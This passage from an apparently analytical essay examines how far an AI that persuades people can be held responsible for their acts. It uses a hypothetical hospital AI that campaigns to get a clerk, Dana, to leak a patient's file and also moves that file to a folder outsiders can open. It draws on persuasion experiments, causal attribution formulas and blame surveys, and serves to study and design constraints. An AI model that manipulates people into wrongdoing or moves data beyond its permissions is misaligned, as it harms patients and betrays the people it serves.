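The results weaken the case for relying on a ban on manipulation. Going by the second experiment, a rule that let the AI give facts about the issue but use none of the other techniques would reduce the rise in signing from 23.7 points with the strongest strategy to 16.2. That would leave more than two-thirds of the effect. The rise might be smaller still if the AI also had to disclose its aim, which these experiments did not test.

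They also suggest that Dana may not need convincing. If she already sympathises with the researchers, an AI could help her plan to send the file before her shift ends without telling her anything new about the study. Tests of how well an AI changes opinions could miss this, so they would be a poor basis for a threshold rule.

### From paid surveys to a hospital

The researchers paid participants to talk to an AI, but outside a survey, most people can end the conversation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) concludes that AI's persuasive power in studies has not carried over to the real world, where campaigns and intelligence agencies could already be using it. Linch (2026) also doubts that AI out-persuades professionals outside the lab, but adds in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that it is surprisingly hard to know.

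A hospital's AI would get clerks' attention more easily, because they have to use it to do their jobs. It could also talk to Dana every day, whereas the petition signers had a single short conversation. But the persuaders in these experiments asked only for a signature or a few pence, while Dana would be risking her job and betraying a patient's confidence. Clerks may therefore be easier to reach than the public but harder to persuade, and neither set of experiments measured which effect is larger.

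An older experiment is closer to Dana's case in one respect, because the AI encouraged people to break a rule. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. Reporting a one was worth £0.50 and a six £3, though only a random tenth of participants received the money. Most participants first read a paragraph of advice written by either a person or GPT-J, a primitive language model by current standards.

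Honest reports would average 3.5. People who read no advice averaged 3.99, and those who read AI-written advice to cheat averaged 4.60. Advice written by humans had the same effect. Telling people that an AI had written the advice made no difference, which is another reason to doubt that a label would protect Dana.

AI-written advice to be honest also had no effect. People who read it reported an average of 4.01. The participants already had a reason to cheat, and the bad advice may have given them an excuse. Those who read it rated over-reporting as more acceptable and more common than did those who read the advice to be honest. If this pattern holds elsewhere, an AI that has talked someone into wrongdoing may find it harder to talk them out of it than it was to talk them into it. A duty to correct bad advice would then be a weak substitute for not giving it. This is a conjecture, since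 nobody in the experiment read both kinds of advice.

Later research has used much stronger models in live conversation, but until recently it mostly measured opinions. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Work from 2026 cited in the debating study reports that AI can also change people's moral views, lead them to adopt conspiracy beliefs and get them to buy things. None of the acts studied closely resembles Dana's. Signing a petition wrongs nobody, and the people who lied about a die roll cheated only the researchers who had given them the opportunity.

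### The share of acts due to the AI

Suppose that a fraction *p*₀ of people do X without persuasion and a fraction *p*₁ do it after persuasion. Of the acts in the persuaded group, the share due to the AI is

share = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

This share depends on both the rise in signing and how many people would have signed anyway. The table applies the 19.7-point rise to four assumed rates of signing anyway.

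| Would sign without persuasion | Sign after persuasion | Share of signatures due to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24.7% | 80% |
| 10% | 29.7% | 66% |
| 30% | 49.7% | 40% |
| 50% | 69.7% | 28% |

The same persuasive effect can therefore account for most of the signatures or a minority of them. The formula also makes several assumptions:

1. The persuaded and unpersuaded groups would otherwise have behaved alike.
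2. The AI puts off nobody who would have done X without it.
3. One person's conversation does not affect what another person does.
4. The rate *p*₀ describes the right alternative to persuasion.

Random assignment satisfies the first assumption in an experiment. The third is reasonable for strangers taking an online survey, but not for clerks who have lunch together.

The second assumption, which statisticians call monotonicity, is less certain. Some people may refuse to sign because they dislike being pushed by the AI. Suppose 30% of participants would have signed without the AI, but it put off some of them, equal to 5% of all participants. To produce the same rise, it must have persuaded 24.7% of participants to sign who otherwise would not have, so its share of the signatures is 50% rather than 40%. The formula therefore gives a minimum. Without the second assumption, the two rates are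 compatible with any share from 40% to 100%.

The fourth assumption depends on what "without the AI" means. In the petition experiments, the control group also got the chance to sign. If nobody had mentioned the petition, hardly anyone would have looked for it that afternoon. Induced acts include those that depend on the AI's offer, so an AI that brings people the petition has induced nearly all the signatures. In Dana's case, engineers would have to decide whether to compare the campaign with a neutral mention of the study or with no mention at all.

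The result also depends on how X is defined, as the die experiment shows. Without advice, 20.7% of people reported a six, and with AI-written advice to cheat, 32.4% did. By the formula, the advice accounts for about 36% of the sixes reported by the people who received it. But some of those sixes were real, since an honest group would report a six 16.7% of the time. If everyone who rolled a six said so, false sixes rose from about 4% of reports to about 16%, and the advice was responsible for about 75% of the false sixes among those who received it. A hospital would get a similarly misleading answer if it counted every file that clerks sent instead of only those sent without consent.

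### Which signers the AI induced

Suppose 1,000 people talk to the AI, and 30% of them would have signed without it. There are then 497 signatures, of which about 197 are due to the AI. But it's impossible to tell which ones, because every signer had the conversation and nobody can observe what they would have done without it. In the die experiment, the rolls were private, so the researchers can't even tell which individuals lied.

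A court might ask whether the AI more likely than not induced each signature, which is the usual standard in a civil case. But a modest change in the share of people who would have signed anyway, which is unknown, can reverse the finding for every signer. If that share is 10%, each signer has a 66% chance of having been induced, so the court would attribute all 297 signatures to the AI, about 100 of them wrongly. If it is 30%, the chance is 40%, so the court would attribute none of the 497 signatures to the AI, even though it induced about 197.

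Asking the signers would help a little, but people are often unsure why they did something, and the question is harder to answer if the AI hid its aim. Better information about each person, such as whether they supported the petition before the conversation, would help more. Investigators could then calculate separate shares for supporters and others, but they would still be working with probabilities.

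The AI could use the same information beforehand, without knowing what any individual would otherwise have done. To use invented figures, suppose a conversation raises the chance of signing from 40% to 70% among supporters, and from 2% to 5% among everyone else. If signing were a forbidden act with a weight of −1, the foresight version would score a conversation with a supporter at −0.3 and a conversation with anyone else at −0.03, which rounds to zero on a scale of tenths.

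The AI raises the chance of signing far more among supporters than among others, but many supporters would have signed anyway. As a result, a supporter who signs has a 43% chance of having been induced, compared with 60% for anyone else who signs. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of how much a message adds to the risk is therefore a poor guide to who should count as induced afterwards.

Engineers can check the AI's forecasts by having it predict how many clerks will respond to each version of a message, then sending the versions to randomly chosen clerks, using dummy files, and comparing the responses with the predictions. This would show whether the AI's estimates were right on average, but not whether the AI had changed Dana's mind.

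The aim version depends less on tracing acts to the AI. In the petition experiments, the AI's aim is clear from its written instructions, whether or not a particular signer would have signed anyway. A hospital's AI is unlikely to have instructions to campaign for the release of files, so engineers would have to infer its aim from its behaviour. But they can test that one system repeatedly, while the causation version requires working out separately for every clerk whether the AI caused the act.

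### Agent-specific effects

Tracing an act to an AI is harder when the AI acts as well as talks, or when several people respond to one another. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) developed a way to isolate the part of an action's effect that comes through other agents' responses.

Their main example is a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI recommends treatment C, a clinician lets the recommendation stand, and the patient does badly. A calculation suggests that the patient would probably have recovered if the AI had recommended treatment E. This might be because E is the better treatment, or because recommending E would have prompted the clinician to step in and choose something else. To find the part that runs through the clinician, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare three imagined worlds:

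1. The AI recommends E, and the model works out what the clinician would do from then on.
2. The AI recommends C, and the model works out what the AI would do from then on.
3. The AI acts as it does in the second world, while the clinician acts as in the first.

Let *a* be the action under study, *a*\* the one it is compared with, and *y* the outcome. The effect that runs through the other agent is

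*P*(*y* | AI acts as under *a*\*, other agent acts as under *a*) − *P*(*y* | both act as under *a*\*)

Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives also depend on how one part of the world would respond to something that did not happen. But following paths through a causal diagram can give the wrong answer over several steps. For example, a clinician might ignore the AI's recommendations and step in only when the patient's condition becomes critical. The AI's first choice can still affect what the clinician does later by changing the patient's condition. The three-world method includes this effect, but one natural path-specific calculation always puts it at zero.

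In the hospital example, suppose the AI campaigns to persuade Dana and also moves the patient's file to a folder that outsiders can open. To use invented figures, the research team has a 30% chance of getting the file if the AI does neither, and a 90% chance if it does both. If the file stayed where it was but Dana behaved as she does after the campaign, the chance would be 50%. Of the 60-point rise, 20 points come from Dana's response alone. The other 40 depend on the AI moving the file, an act that a ban on its own releases might already cover.

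When the AI only writes to Dana, as in (B), its whole effect runs through her, so the measure is just *p*₁ − *p*₀. We also can't use it to decide whose act the release was. Someone who wants to treat the release as Dana's act could subtract her part of the effect from the AI's account, and someone who wants to attribute it to the AI could use the same number as the AI's penalty.

Calculating the number requires a structural causal model, which is a set of equations giving each event, including each person's choice, as a function of its causes and a hidden random factor. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that observed behaviour is generally not enough to work out the effects, and note that experimental data would not remove the problem. The effects can be worked out under a further assumption, noise monotonicity, which requires that each event's possible values have an order and that, for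 any fixed values of its other causes, raising the hidden factor never lowers the event's value.

For Dana, the hidden factor might be how willing she is to bend rules that day, and the outcomes might be ordered from refusing to sending. The assumption fails if the same defiant mood would lead her to send the file if left alone but refuse if the AI pushed her. In a yes-or-no case, noise monotonicity implies that the message shifts everyone it affects in the same direction, so it rules out an AI that persuades some people and puts off others.

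The researchers tested their method in a simulation of sepsis treatment, looking at alternative actions that would very probably have saved a patient. At one fairly high setting of the clinician's trust in the AI, close to 40% of the AI's alternative actions owed most of their benefit to how the clinician would have responded. In a second simulation, small errors in the model of the agents' behaviour had a limited effect on the estimates, but assuming the wrong order for their actions could make the estimates much worse. The researchers had set the simulated clinician's rules themselves. No hospital has a comparable model of its clerks, and an AI that had one could use it to persuade them.

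### Whom people blame

If designers can't use causation to decide who is responsible for an act an AI persuaded someone to do, they might turn to what most people think. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants a story about the hacking of hundreds of bank accounts. In some versions a man named Henry instructs an AI, which does the hacking, and in others the AI instructs Henry. The instruction is either to hack the bank or just to "generate money quickly", in which case whoever receives it comes up with the idea of hacking. Participants rated how much blame Henry and the AI each deserved, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

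| Who does what | Instruction | Blame for Henry | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI instructs, Henry hacks | Hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
| AI instructs, Henry hacks | Make money quickly | 94 | 26 |
| Henry instructs, AI hacks | Hack the bank | 87 | 47 |
| Henry instructs, AI hacks | Make money quickly | 50 | 74 |

Participants gave Henry 87 points of blame when he ordered the hack, but gave an AI 57 for the same order. Whenever the instruction was to hack the bank, they also blamed Henry more than the AI, whether he gave the order or carried it out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less autonomous than a human. People would then see an AI that follows an order as doing what its user makes it do, but think that a man who follows an AI's order could have refused.

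The ratings in the first row add up to 144, so participants did not treat blame as a fixed amount to be divided between Henry and the AI. But when a further study added a careless developer to the story, people blamed the user less, especially when the hacking was the AI's idea. Their view of the AI hardly changed. These results are therefore somewhat reassuring for designers who count Dana's release against the AI, but those designers cannot assume that the public will still blame Dana just as much.

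The study doesn't test the kind of case on which the rules disagree most, where the AI sets out to get the bank hacked by telling Henry true facts, as Stringer does with Omar. In both stories where Henry does the hacking, the AI gives him an instruction. The story with the explicit order is also the only one of the two that calls the AI "rogue", which may have added to the blame the AI received.

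Even a perfect survey would not settle how to design the constraint. Carro and Lagnado call their work descriptive, and hope it will help explain how ordinary judgements of cause affect law and politics. Jurors may well reason as the study's participants did, and a law that departs too far from such judgements could lose public support, as Kadish warned. But people assign blame after the harm, partly according to what they think someone deserves, whereas a constraint has to specify beforehand what the AI may say. Designers can forbid the AI to tell people to rob banks without first deciding whether it could deserve blame.

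A designer who followed public opinion would also end up with an odd rule that holds the AI to a lower standard than Henry, because people blamed the AI less than a human for the same order. They seem to have been lenient because they doubt the AI's autonomy, but Henry can rob the bank on its instructions whether or not it is autonomous.

Blame also depends on how the AI is described. In one version of the story, Henry asks for money and the AI decides to hack the bank. When Carro and Lagnado described that AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, the average blame for Henry fell from 50 to 28, even though his request was the same. If an attribution rule followed such judgements, a developer could change who was held responsible for an act by describing its system differently.
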